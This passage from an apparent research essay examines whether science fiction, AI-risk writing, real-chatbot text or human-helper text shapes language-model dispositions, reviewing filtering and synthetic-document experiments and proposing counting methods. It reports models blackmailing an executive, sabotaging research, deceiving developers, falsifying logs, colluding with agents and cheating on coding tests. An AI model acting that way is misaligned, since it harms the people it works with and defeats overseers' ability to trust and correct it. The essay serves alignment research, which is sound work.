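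The scenario documents reduced bad choices far more than either set of stories did, and Tice and colleagues call the results for stories negative. The special-token stories helped somewhat when the prompt told the model that it was the being in them. It then made fewer bad choices than the unfiltered model. But this model had trained on filtered text, which lowered the rate even without stories, so the stories may explain only part of the difference.

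The materials differed in much more than form, so the comparison does not establish that fiction has little influence. The rewritten novels average about 169,000 tokens each, the special-token stories 12,000 and the scenario documents only about 740. Much of a novel is about the river, the weather and the other characters, while a scenario document is almost entirely about what an AI did and why. Scenario documents also describe the kind of dilemma that the test asks about, such as whether to deceive developers, which a loyal companion on a raft rarely faces. Tice and colleagues mention both differences and add that a model of this size may be unable to generalise from one kind of situation to the other.

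The best-performing set also contained some science-fiction passages and film plots. None of the three sets contained a villain, so the experiment can't show whether villains like HAL make models behave worse. It shows only that long stories about pleasant AIs prepared models poorly for a test about deception and power.

### Why the results don't identify a class of text

The main experiment is strong evidence that text about AI affects what a model expects an AI to do, because the four models had the same architecture and post-training and differed mainly in that text. But each change altered several classes of text at once.

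The filter removed documents that mentioned HAL 9000, AI-safety organisations or OpenAI, so it reduced AI fiction, AI-risk discussion and real-assistant text together. The whole 14-point improvement could have come from removing AI-risk discussion, with the fiction making no difference, or the other way round. One kind of text could even have been helping while another did more harm.

The synthetic documents have a similar problem, because they took the form of research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, stories and film plots. But all of them, even the stories and film plots, retold dilemmas that Claude had taken from writing about AI safety. If the documents belong mainly to one class, it is therefore AI-risk writing.

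The test favours the same class of text because its questions concern deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and resisting retraining, which are standard topics in essays on AI risk. A test based on films might ask whether an AI would lock the crew out of a spaceship or turn a defence network on the public. Removing fiction from the training data could change those answers a lot while hardly changing answers about a model's training pipeline.

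### How far the effect reaches

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested whether the effect would carry over to a reasoning model in situations more realistic than two-choice questions about fictional dilemmas. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs and another on the same number about misbehaving AIs. The third skipped this stage. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, partly through reinforcement learning. They left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the documents.

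As expected, the model trained on text about good AIs did best on Tice and colleagues' own questions, followed by the untreated model and then the model trained on text about bad AIs. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

The order did not hold in chat tests, which included questions about the model's goals, a version of the blackmail scenario, and real ChatGPT conversations selected because they tended to produce deception. Whether the AIs in the documents were good or bad made little difference on five of the seven tests. Training on documents about good AIs gave better results in the blackmail scenario, while training on documents about bad AIs did so on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both models did at least as well as the untreated one on every test.

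In agentic tests, where a model completes a task in several steps, the three versions were about equal on average. Some of these tests measured whether a model cheated on a coding problem that had no honest solution. The version trained on text about good AIs did best at not colluding with other agents and not falsifying logs, but worst on a test of verifying long documents.

If the models had simply been copying the AIs in the documents, stories of misconduct should have made them behave worse than no documents. OpenAI suggests that both sets may have made the subject of alignment more prominent, which could help a model learn good behaviour later. Or the documents may have made the models better at recognising a test, in which case their scores could improve without any change in how they behave elsewhere.

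Text about AI may still influence realistic behaviour. The study used about 340 million tokens of one kind of document, at one stage of training, and the researchers present the results as preliminary. But it is a good reason not to treat the fall from 45% to 9% in Tice and colleagues' results as a measure of how much an assistant would improve in actual use. Much of that effect may depend on how closely the test questions match the documents.

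### Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail

Anthropic has made the most specific claim about science fiction. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models blackmailed an executive in the 2025 experiments. They considered three explanations. Training for good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded such conduct, the conduct might have spread from another part of post-training, such as capability training, or safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with expectations from pretraining.

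They think the third explanation is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour used ordinary chats, without the tools an agent uses to read email or send messages. They think Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way it had learned in pretraining to expect an AI to behave, most likely from science fiction.

As part of their evidence, they put Claude Sonnet 4 in a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research, and called the AI either Claude or another name chosen at random. It misbehaved considerably more under the other names, though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. This supports the idea that post-training had attached good behaviour to a character called Claude, and that the model relied more on other sources when the prompt described someone else. The result doesn't identify those sources, which could include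 HAL, an essay about deceptive AI, or a thriller about a ruthless employee.

They also argue against the first two explanations by pointing out that misconduct fell during reinforcement learning, even in a model that had received no special documents. But that run used only training tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so an improvement was to be expected. It gives little evidence about whether training on code or mathematics had taught earlier models to pursue a goal by any means. Blackmail may therefore still have grown out of a habit of completing tasks.

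The rest of the evidence comes from adding text. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues gave a base model Claude's constitution and had it write stories about a superintelligent AI that followed the constitution. They then trained another base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by ordinary chats. This model misbehaved significantly less than one trained only on the chats, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or similar misconduct.

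The largest fall in blackmail that the researchers report for this kind of training, from 65% to 19%, came from a mixture of stories and documents about the constitution, so it was not the effect of stories alone. The documents imitated web pages such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. When the researchers added about 12,000 stories to the other documents, blackmail and similar misconduct fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, which is a better guide to the stories' contribution.

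Those 12,000 stories described an AI's thoughts as it set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Kutasov and colleagues believe this attention to psychological health matters, but they admit that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well. The result differs from Tice and colleagues' negative result for stories. Anthropic used more capable models and stories that explained the character's decisions, and it tested the models in a scenario that reads like a story. Any of these differences could explain the different results.

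### Why a cure by stories doesn't show that stories were the cause

Suppose the model gives some weight to characters who would blackmail the executive and some to characters who wouldn't. A blackmail rate of 65% corresponds to odds of 65 to 35, and a rate of 19% to odds of 19 to 81. Training reduced the odds by a factor of about eight:

(65 ÷ 35) ÷ (19 ÷ 81) ≈ 7.9

Stories about good AIs could achieve this by multiplying the weight of the well-behaved characters by eight without changing the weight of the blackmailers. The calculation is the same whether the blackmailers came from science fiction, essays on AI risk or crime novels. These stories could even outweigh a habit that post-training had rewarded, in which case the blackmail would not have come from the pretraining text at all.

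In the same paper, Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misconduct without using stories. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. In one, the person in charge of cybersecurity for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to act more freely without human approval. The AI in these conversations has no dilemma of its own, and nobody threatens it. Yet 3 million tokens of them reduced misconduct in three scenarios, including blackmail, about as much as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests. Both datasets lowered the rate from 22% to around 1%.

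A remedy's success doesn't show what caused the problem. Nobody concludes from this result that Claude blackmailed people because its corpus contained too little good advice, and the success of the stories is no better evidence that science fiction was the cause.

The successful training sets all explain why an action is right. When the researchers trained Claude on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined to misbehave, its rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also discussed the AI's values brought the rate down to about 3%. The advice conversations depended on a similar step, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

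Showing that science fiction caused the blackmail would require removing science fiction from the pretraining corpus, leaving in the essays and crime novels, and checking whether the blackmail became rarer. Anthropic didn't run this test, but its evidence makes it likely that the model's expectations from pretraining played a part, since changing those expectations changed the behaviour. Attributing them to science fiction relies on a reasonable guess about what the pretraining text contains.

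### What a plain description can do

Science fiction is a plausible influence because it has characters for a model to imitate. The Pangolin experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023) shows that a model can also act on a plain statement about an assistant, with no example to copy.

A sentence in an essay could work the same way. If many documents say that advanced AI systems hide their goals from their developers, a model writing as an advanced AI system has a description to follow, even if none of those documents shows such a system speaking. Product reviews and documentation may also influence a model through their descriptions of chatbots, apart from any transcripts they contain.

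Kutasov and colleagues found that documents can be better than conversations for teaching a model facts about its character. They wrote documents about Claude's constitution, then turned the same information into chats in which a user asked about the assistant's values and the assistant answered. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution more accurately and made up less about it. The advantage was small on open-ended questions. Among models trained on different sets of documents, those that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had learned more than how to recite the text.

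A model can learn a description without applying it to itself. After this training, the models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. The Pangolin experiment avoided this problem because the prompt identified the model as Pangolin. The effect of an essay about "AI systems" depends on whether the model treats the Assistant as one of them, which it may do more readily when a prompt mentions shutdown than when someone asks for help with a spreadsheet.

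### Values from text that isn't about AI

The experiments so far changed an assistant's behaviour with text about AIs or with conversations in which an AI speaks. Minder and colleagues changed it with the comments described earlier, which judged web pages by a written set of values. Most of the pages were unrelated to AI. They then tested the finished assistants on dilemmas about AI conduct, such as whether to report faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug. The larger model trained with comments throughout pretraining chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the untreated model. Removing harmful web pages produced no such improvement.

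A model can therefore learn how an AI should act in a dilemma without reading about AIs in dilemmas. This weakens the argument that the Assistant must have learned its conduct from text about AI because it identifies itself as an AI. However, the comments aren't purely human-helper text, since each followed a special token marking the assistant as the speaker.

Minder and colleagues varied whether post-training used that token and whether its replies expressed the same values and manner as the comments. The improvement on AI dilemmas depended on the replies matching the comments, while using the same token had only a small effect. This fits the tracer experiments, in which a character's behaviour mattered more than whether the story called it an AI.

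In another test, they removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the written values. The finished assistant still cited that article, on average at 21% of the usual rate, while the untreated model never did. The assistant must therefore have learned to cite it in pretraining.

One result seems to conflict with the Pangolin experiment. When Minder and colleagues wrote the comments in the third person, the model did hardly better than an untreated one on questions about the written values. A first-person voice may therefore matter for teaching a way of judging things, while a description is enough to teach a simple fact such as which language to use. But they tried this only on a smaller model pretrained on 100 billion tokens. At that size, even the first-person comments had little effect on the model's answers to the AI dilemmas, so the comparison can't show which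 voice would work better for those dilemmas.

The two pretraining studies also differ on the effect of adding text late in training. Tice and colleagues' late documents worked well, but Minder and colleagues' late comments didn't improve responses to the AI dilemmas. The documents described situations much like those in the test, so a model could apply them directly. The comments were about other subjects, so the model had to work out general values from them, which may take longer. If that is right, a few vivid texts about shutdown late in training could affect how a model responds to shutdown, while its broader character would depend on a great deal of earlier text that never mentions AI.

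### How to separate the classes

Because documents seen late in training affect base models so much, researchers could compare the classes of text without pretraining a new model for each. They could train separate copies of one finished base model on different versions of the same events. In the first version, a story, an AI learns that engineers will retrain it and hides a record of its goals. The second is a safety essay that describes this as a risk, and the third is a report of it happening with a real chatbot. The fourth replaces the AI with a civil servant who hides a file from a new minister.

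The texts would need to be the same length and give the same space to the decision, or the experiment could have the same problem as the rewritten novels. The test should draw equally on films, safety essays, reports about chatbots, and office life. It should also include some longer tasks, since OpenAI's results show that a multiple-choice test may reveal little about them. Several training runs for each class would show how much the results vary by chance. The researchers should also test every copy again after post-training.

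This would measure the effect each class of text can have when a developer adds it, but not how much each class contributes to an ordinary corpus, where several classes may teach a model the same thing. To measure that, researchers have to remove the classes separately and together. The following numbers are invented.

| Text removed before pretraining | Bad choices |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| AI fiction | 43% |
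| AI-risk discussion | 41% |
| Both | 33% |

Removing the classes one at a time lowers the rate by 2 and 4 points, but removing both lowers it by 12. The other 6 points appear only when both are removed, because the model can learn much of how it predicts an AI will behave from either class alone. A researcher who removed only the fiction would wrongly conclude that it had almost no influence. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one of their models at about $35,000. They already have the unfiltered model, so the other three would cost about $105,000.

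## Choosing which texts to count

Researchers need a rule for deciding which documents belong to a class of text before they can measure how common it is or remove it from a corpus. The right rule depends on the hypothesis. A search for "AI" finds robot stories and chatbot reviews, but it misses nearly all the text that would matter if assistants model themselves on human helpers. If they model themselves on real chatbots, the result depends heavily on when the corpus was collected.

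### A counting rule for each hypothesis

| Main source | What to count | Unit | What to record | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI fiction | Stories, scripts and plot summaries with an invented AI character | A scene in which the AI makes a choice | The AI's role, manner, conduct and fate | Stories in which robots are only scenery |
| AI-risk discussion | Non-fiction about how AIs might deceive, seek power or escape control | A passage that makes a claim about AI behaviour | The conduct it predicts, and for which systems | News about chips or jobs, and "risk" in other senses |
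| Real-assistant text | Reviews, documentation and transcripts of existing chatbots | A chatbot's reply, or a passage describing one | The chatbot's name, the date, its conduct, and whether anyone addresses it as "you" | Company news that doesn't describe a chatbot's behaviour |
| Human-helper text | Advice, teaching and support from people | An exchange between a helper and the person they help | The helper's role, manner and expertise | Sales pages and lists of links |

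If post-training is the main source, researchers should count training conversations instead of web pages. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 safety examples.

Existing tools label web pages in ways that don't match these classes. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats. None of the topics is AI. The Creative Writing format covers short stories, chapters of novels, poems and lyrics, but a film transcript belongs under Audio Transcript, and an encyclopedia's plot summary would probably go under Knowledge Article. Counting only Creative Writing could therefore miss much of the text about HAL.

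The same labels work better for human-helper text, because Q&A Forum, Tutorial, FAQ and Customer Support are all formats. They give a rough first estimate of how much of this text there is, which a search for AI terms can't do. The estimate would still need checking by hand, since a recipe counts as a tutorial and a lot of good advice appears in comment sections.

Grouping pages automatically by similarity is a poor substitute for labels. When Wettig and colleagues tried it, the groups matched topic much more closely than format. A story about a rogue robot and an essay about one could easily end up in the same group.

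### Documents, tokens and scenes

Counting documents instead of tokens can reverse a comparison. The rewritten novels in Tice and colleagues' experiment with stories contained about 881 million tokens, while the scenario documents contained about 500 million. But there were only 5,219 novels and roughly 680,000 scenario documents, or about 130 scenario documents for every novel.

Neither unit measures how often an AI did something that a model could learn from. A novel might contain three scenes in which the AI makes a choice, and a 700-word document might consist of one such scene. The scene is therefore a better unit for fiction, though someone has to read the text to count scenes.

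For news and essays, a short passage may be enough. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people write about AI, analysed only the text within two sentences of a search term in newspaper articles, an average of 84 words. Using the complete articles gave similar results but fewer topics specific to AI. Short passages would work badly for a novel, where the sentences around HAL's name may not show what HAL does.

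### What to record about each character

*Story Imprinting* recommends considering both a behaviour and the kind of character that shows it. This follows from the affinity effect, and it means that counting "good" and "bad" AIs is too coarse. A rude robot that saves the crew may influence the Assistant less than a polite one that lies to them. Researchers should therefore record role, manner and conduct separately.

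The count should include what happens to each AI, because a text predictor also learns what tends to happen next. It learns a different sequence from a story in which an AI lies and gets away with it than from one in which the crew finds out. These details should be recorded scene by scene because characters change. In *2001*, HAL is polite, kills most of the crew and ends up disconnected. In *2010*, HAL cooperates and the crew leaves it behind.

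The researchers should also note whether the text describes an AI in the third person, is written in an AI's voice as "I", or addresses an AI as "you". The experiments with Claude's constitution and with first-person comments suggest that this can matter. Published system prompts and open letters to future AIs address an AI directly, and a model may apply them to the Assistant more readily than it applies an essay about "AI systems".

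Some documents need two labels. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examined 573,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and classed 34% as requests for fiction. It defined fiction broadly, as anything imaginative or not based on real-world facts. If ChatGPT writes a story about a murderous robot, the transcript contains both an obliging assistant and a fictional villain, and a count with only one label per document would miss one of them. Researchers should record both labels and report how many documents have both, so that nobody counts those documents twice when adding the classes together.

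### When the corpus was collected

Tice and colleagues pretrained their models on text from DCLM, a collection of web pages. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced DCLM, describes its source as all the pre-2023 data in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, so the corpus can contain only about a month of writing about it. Its text about real assistants must mostly concern Siri, Alexa and older chatbots.

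ChatGPT transcripts probably don't explain the 14-point improvement in the filtering experiment, because the pretraining corpus had hardly any to remove. They may still have contributed, since nearly half of the midtraining text came from ClimbMix, a 2025 collection that may include later pages.

A corpus collected today would contain far more text by and about chatbots. Pew Research Center ran an AI-text detector on almost half a million English web pages from Common Crawl for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026). In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did over a third of those published after ChatGPT's release. On .com sites, the share rose from about 1% in 2022 to 9.4% in January 2026. The 1% from before ChatGPT was probably mostly detector errors, so the true shares may be slightly lower.

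Most AI-written pages are probably not about AI. A gardening article that someone wrote with ChatGPT falls outside all four classes, and a search for chatbot names would miss it, yet the next model may learn the Assistant's manner from it. To test the real-assistant hypothesis, a study should therefore count AI-written pages separately and report the collection date with the count.

Quality filtering also changes which texts a model is trained on. According to Wettig and colleagues, one filter built for DCLM selects text resembling a reference set made mostly of GPT-4 conversations. It could therefore favour pages that sound like an assistant, even if people wrote them before ChatGPT existed. The educational filter in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) favours pages about teaching and history and reduces the share of pages about entertainment, film and theatre, which probably include many about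 fictional AIs. Researchers should therefore count texts in the final training mixture rather than in the raw crawl.

### How a blocklist flagged 9.3% of a corpus

The most relevant published count comes from the keyword filter that Tice and colleagues used to remove text about AI. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. These figures don't measure how much of the web is about AI, or how much is about dangerous AI.

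The filter's first stage flags any document that contains one of 221 terms, such as the name of a fictional AI or an AI company. The second stage flags any document that contains both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a word from one of four other lists, most of them negative. The two words can be anywhere in the document.

| Category | Number of terms | Examples | One term is enough |
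|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional AIs | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet, GLaDOS | Yes |
| AI-safety organisations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research | Yes |
| AI companies | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind | Yes |
| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, RLHF, transformer | Yes |
| Intelligent entities | 128 | AI, robot, autonomous system | No |
| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, manipulates, deceives | No |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, misaligned, evil | No |
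| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | No |
| Existential-risk terms | 33 | existential risk, extinction | No |

Some false hits are easy to predict from the list. "Transformer" can also mean a piece of electrical equipment, and "LLM" a law degree. A text in which a school robotics club describes its goals would match the second stage, as would a robot vacuum review that calls a loose cable dangerous. "Agents" with "risk" and "MI" with "risk" were among the 20 most common triggers. Tice and colleagues describe both pairs as related to AI safety, but insurance agents also write about risk, and doctors use "MI" for a heart attack. Tice and colleagues report that the flagged documents include many on biology, ecology and government.

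Even a correctly flagged document may contain no AI character. Tice and colleagues print three flagged documents from their midtraining data. One reports on a public meeting about military uses of AI, and another warns developers about six types of AI to avoid. The third is part of a podcast transcript. Most of it is an advertisement for a free networking course, which is followed by a remark about conflict between humans and an equally intelligent species.

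They accepted such errors because they wanted to be confident of removing most text about AI, and they say the method is probably unsuitable for production training. While building the list, they checked it against 529 documents they had labelled by hand. They aimed to catch all 230 that showed misaligned AIs or other intelligent beings in conflict with humans, while flagging less than 10% of the corpus. The 9.30% therefore partly reflects a limit they had chosen in advance.

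Tice and colleagues drew most of the 529 documents from AI-safety collections and from pages containing science-fiction terms, which would include many hostile machines. The 230 negative documents, 43% of the total, therefore don't show what share of all writing about AI is negative. Tice and colleagues mention that natural examples of well-behaved AIs were rare, but measuring how rare would require a random sample.

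The filter can't measure tone either. Most of the documents it flagged mentioned an intelligent entity together with a negative term, but the lists contain hundreds of negative words and no matching set of positive ones, so the filter could miss a short, cheerful story about a helpful robot.

### Why flagged text needs labelling by hand

A search can also miss relevant text. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) collected 270,929 posts and comments from education communities on Reddit. Of these, 23.1% named a tool such as ChatGPT or Turnitin but never used the word "AI". Adding tool names to a search finds more text about real assistants, but it also brings in pages about other software, such as Turnitin, which is best known for checking essays for plagiarism.

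Texts found by a trained classifier instead of keywords still need checking. Minder and colleagues used a classifier to find harmful web pages in Dolma 3, an open training corpus, and then audited the results. Of 975 documents it had rated severe, only 2.7% were severe and 61% were harmless. The false hits included domain registration records, safety data sheets and source code. These errors mattered little for their purpose, because a harmless page only received an unnecessary comment, but they would badly inflate a count.

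This problem is worse for rare classes. Suppose AI fiction makes up 0.4% of a million documents, and a classifier finds all 4,000 of them but also labels 1% of the other documents as AI fiction. That would add 9,960 false positives, so 71% of the documents labeled AI fiction would be something else.

### Volume and influence

Removing the flagged documents, about 46.5 billion of the 500 billion pretraining tokens, lowered the rate of bad choices by 14 points. Adding 5 billion synthetic tokens about well-behaved AIs, plus another 500 million in midtraining, lowered it by 36 points. Per token, the synthetic text had more than twenty times as much effect as the removal.

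This comparison is rough, because removing text is a different change from adding it. Many of the flagged tokens also had little to do with how AIs behave, whereas the synthetic documents closely matched the test. Still, the comparison shows that the amount of text is a poor predictor of its influence. The same amount of text about misbehaving AIs raised the rate by only 6 points, so equal amounts can also have very different effects.

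### A worked count

All the numbers in this example are invented except the flagged share, 9.3%, which comes from Tice and colleagues. Their figure matches their share of tokens. Their share of documents may have been lower, because long documents have more chances to match. In the example, a researcher runs a filter on one million documents, and it flags 93,000. The researcher then labels 1,000 of the flagged documents, chosen at random, and multiplies each count by 93 to estimate the total among all the flagged documents.

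| Label | Documents in the sample | Estimate for all flagged documents |
|---|---|---|
| Passing mention of AI | 620 | 57,660 |
| Real-assistant text | 200 | 18,600 |
| AI-risk discussion | 60 | 5,580 |
| AI fiction | 40 | 3,720 |
| False hit | 80 | 7,440 |

Only 27,900 of the 93,000 documents belong to a class that the hypotheses are about. The next step is to calculate how far each estimate could be off by chance. For a share p in a sample of n documents, the Wilson interval is:

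(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, fiction makes up between about 3.0% and 5.4% of the flagged documents, or roughly 2,700 to 5,000. This interval doesn't account for disagreement about what counts as fiction. If a stricter reader accepted only 25 of the 40 documents, the estimate would fall to 2,325, below the interval. As with self-reports, two people should label the documents independently.

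The researcher also has to estimate what the filter missed, so they label 2,000 of the 907,000 unflagged documents. They find four with real-assistant text, two with AI fiction and none with AI-risk discussion. The correction for fiction is:

907,000 × 2 ÷ 2,000 = 907 documents

That raises the fiction total to 4,627. The same calculation adds 1,814 documents of real-assistant text, for a total of 20,414. But the estimate of missed fiction rests on only two documents, so its interval runs from about 250 to 3,300. The filter could have missed nearly as much fiction as it found. Labelling thousands more pages at random would narrow this range, but it would take less work to search the unflagged documents for words such as "android" and "ship's computer" and label extra samples from the results. The researcher would then have to make separate estimates for the documents that match the search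 and those that don't, and weight each by the size of its group.

Text in which one person helps another needs its own random sample from the whole corpus, because most of it would be in pages that the filter ignored. If 150 of 1,000 sampled documents contain such text, the estimate for the corpus is 150,000 documents, nearly five times the corrected total for the three AI classes.

### How much more must a story count?

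The researcher can now ask how strongly each document would have to influence the model for a smaller class to matter as much as a larger one. For the flagged documents, the break-even weight for fiction against real-assistant text is:

18,600 ÷ 3,720 = 5

Among the documents that the filter flagged, a fictional document would have to count five times as much as a document about a real chatbot for the two categories to break even. For AI-risk discussion, the break-even weight is about 3.3. Including the texts that the filter missed lowers the figure for fiction to about 4.4.

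Whether a story counts five times as much as a real-assistant text depends on the situation. In the earlier formula for weighing classes of text, this multiplier is the ratio between the two fits. With the invented fits given there, fiction matches a shutdown plot six times as well as real-assistant text does, which is just enough to give fiction the greater weight. In a polite chat, fiction matches only a twenty-fifth as well.

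A researcher should therefore report the three classes under several weightings. The next table uses hypothetical figures. The average document has 800 tokens if it is about a real assistant, 2,000 if it discusses AI risk and 6,000 if it is fiction. An AI faces shutdown or retraining in 4 of the 200 documents about real assistants, 18 of the 60 on AI risk and 10 of the 40 works of fiction. Each percentage is a class's share of the total for all three.

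| Weighting | Real-assistant text | AI-risk discussion | AI fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every document counts equally | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| Every token counts equally | 31% | 23% | 46% |
| Each fictional document counts five times | 43% | 13% | 43% |
| Only documents in which an AI faces shutdown or retraining | 13% | 56% | 31% |

Each class leads or shares the lead under at least one weighting, even though the corpus doesn't change. A researcher could therefore support almost any of the hypotheses by choosing which single row to publish. The last row rests on only 32 labelled documents, so anyone studying shutdown should label more of that kind before relying on it.

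### Errors in moving from counts to dispositions

Publishing the 93,000 as a single total for "text about AI" would hide the passing mentions and false hits, and wouldn't help a developer decide what to filter out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, refers to a "significant amount" of online speculation that AI will be hard to align and suggests filtering it out, but warns that this could make a model worse at helping with alignment research. Removing robot stories would probably not have the same drawback, so a developer needs to know how much of the total each class makes up.

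Repeated pages can also distort the shares. The FineWeb corpus combines 96 snapshots of the web, and its developers removed duplicates within each snapshot but not between them, because removing them across snapshots gave worse models. A page that stayed online for years can therefore appear many times. This could inflate the count of older text, such as plot summaries of *The Terminator*, compared with last month's chatbot reviews. Researchers should report the number of unique documents beside the number the model trains on, and check how a classifier handles copies. In Minder and colleagues' corpus, the classifier scored one copy of a document within each part of the data and applied that score to the others, so a single mistake could be repeated many times.

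Each training stage needs its own count, because the effect of a text can depend on when the model is trained on it. Midtraining made up only about a tenth of Tice and colleagues' tokens, but text added late had a large effect on their base models. A few thousand documents about shutdown could therefore matter more in midtraining than if they were scattered through pretraining.

Researchers can also easily mistake a text's tone for the conduct of the AI in it. The synthetic documents that improved behaviour most often described an AI that considered deceiving its developers and then decided against it. A filter that searches for "AI" near words such as "deceives" would probably flag them as negative. Conversely, an advertisement can have a positive tone even if the chatbot in it flatters its customers.

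Finally, we can't infer a model's disposition even from a perfect count. Tice and colleagues trained one model on 5.5 billion extra tokens about misbehaving AIs, and after post-training it made fewer bad choices than the model trained without them, the opposite of what someone counting those documents would have predicted.
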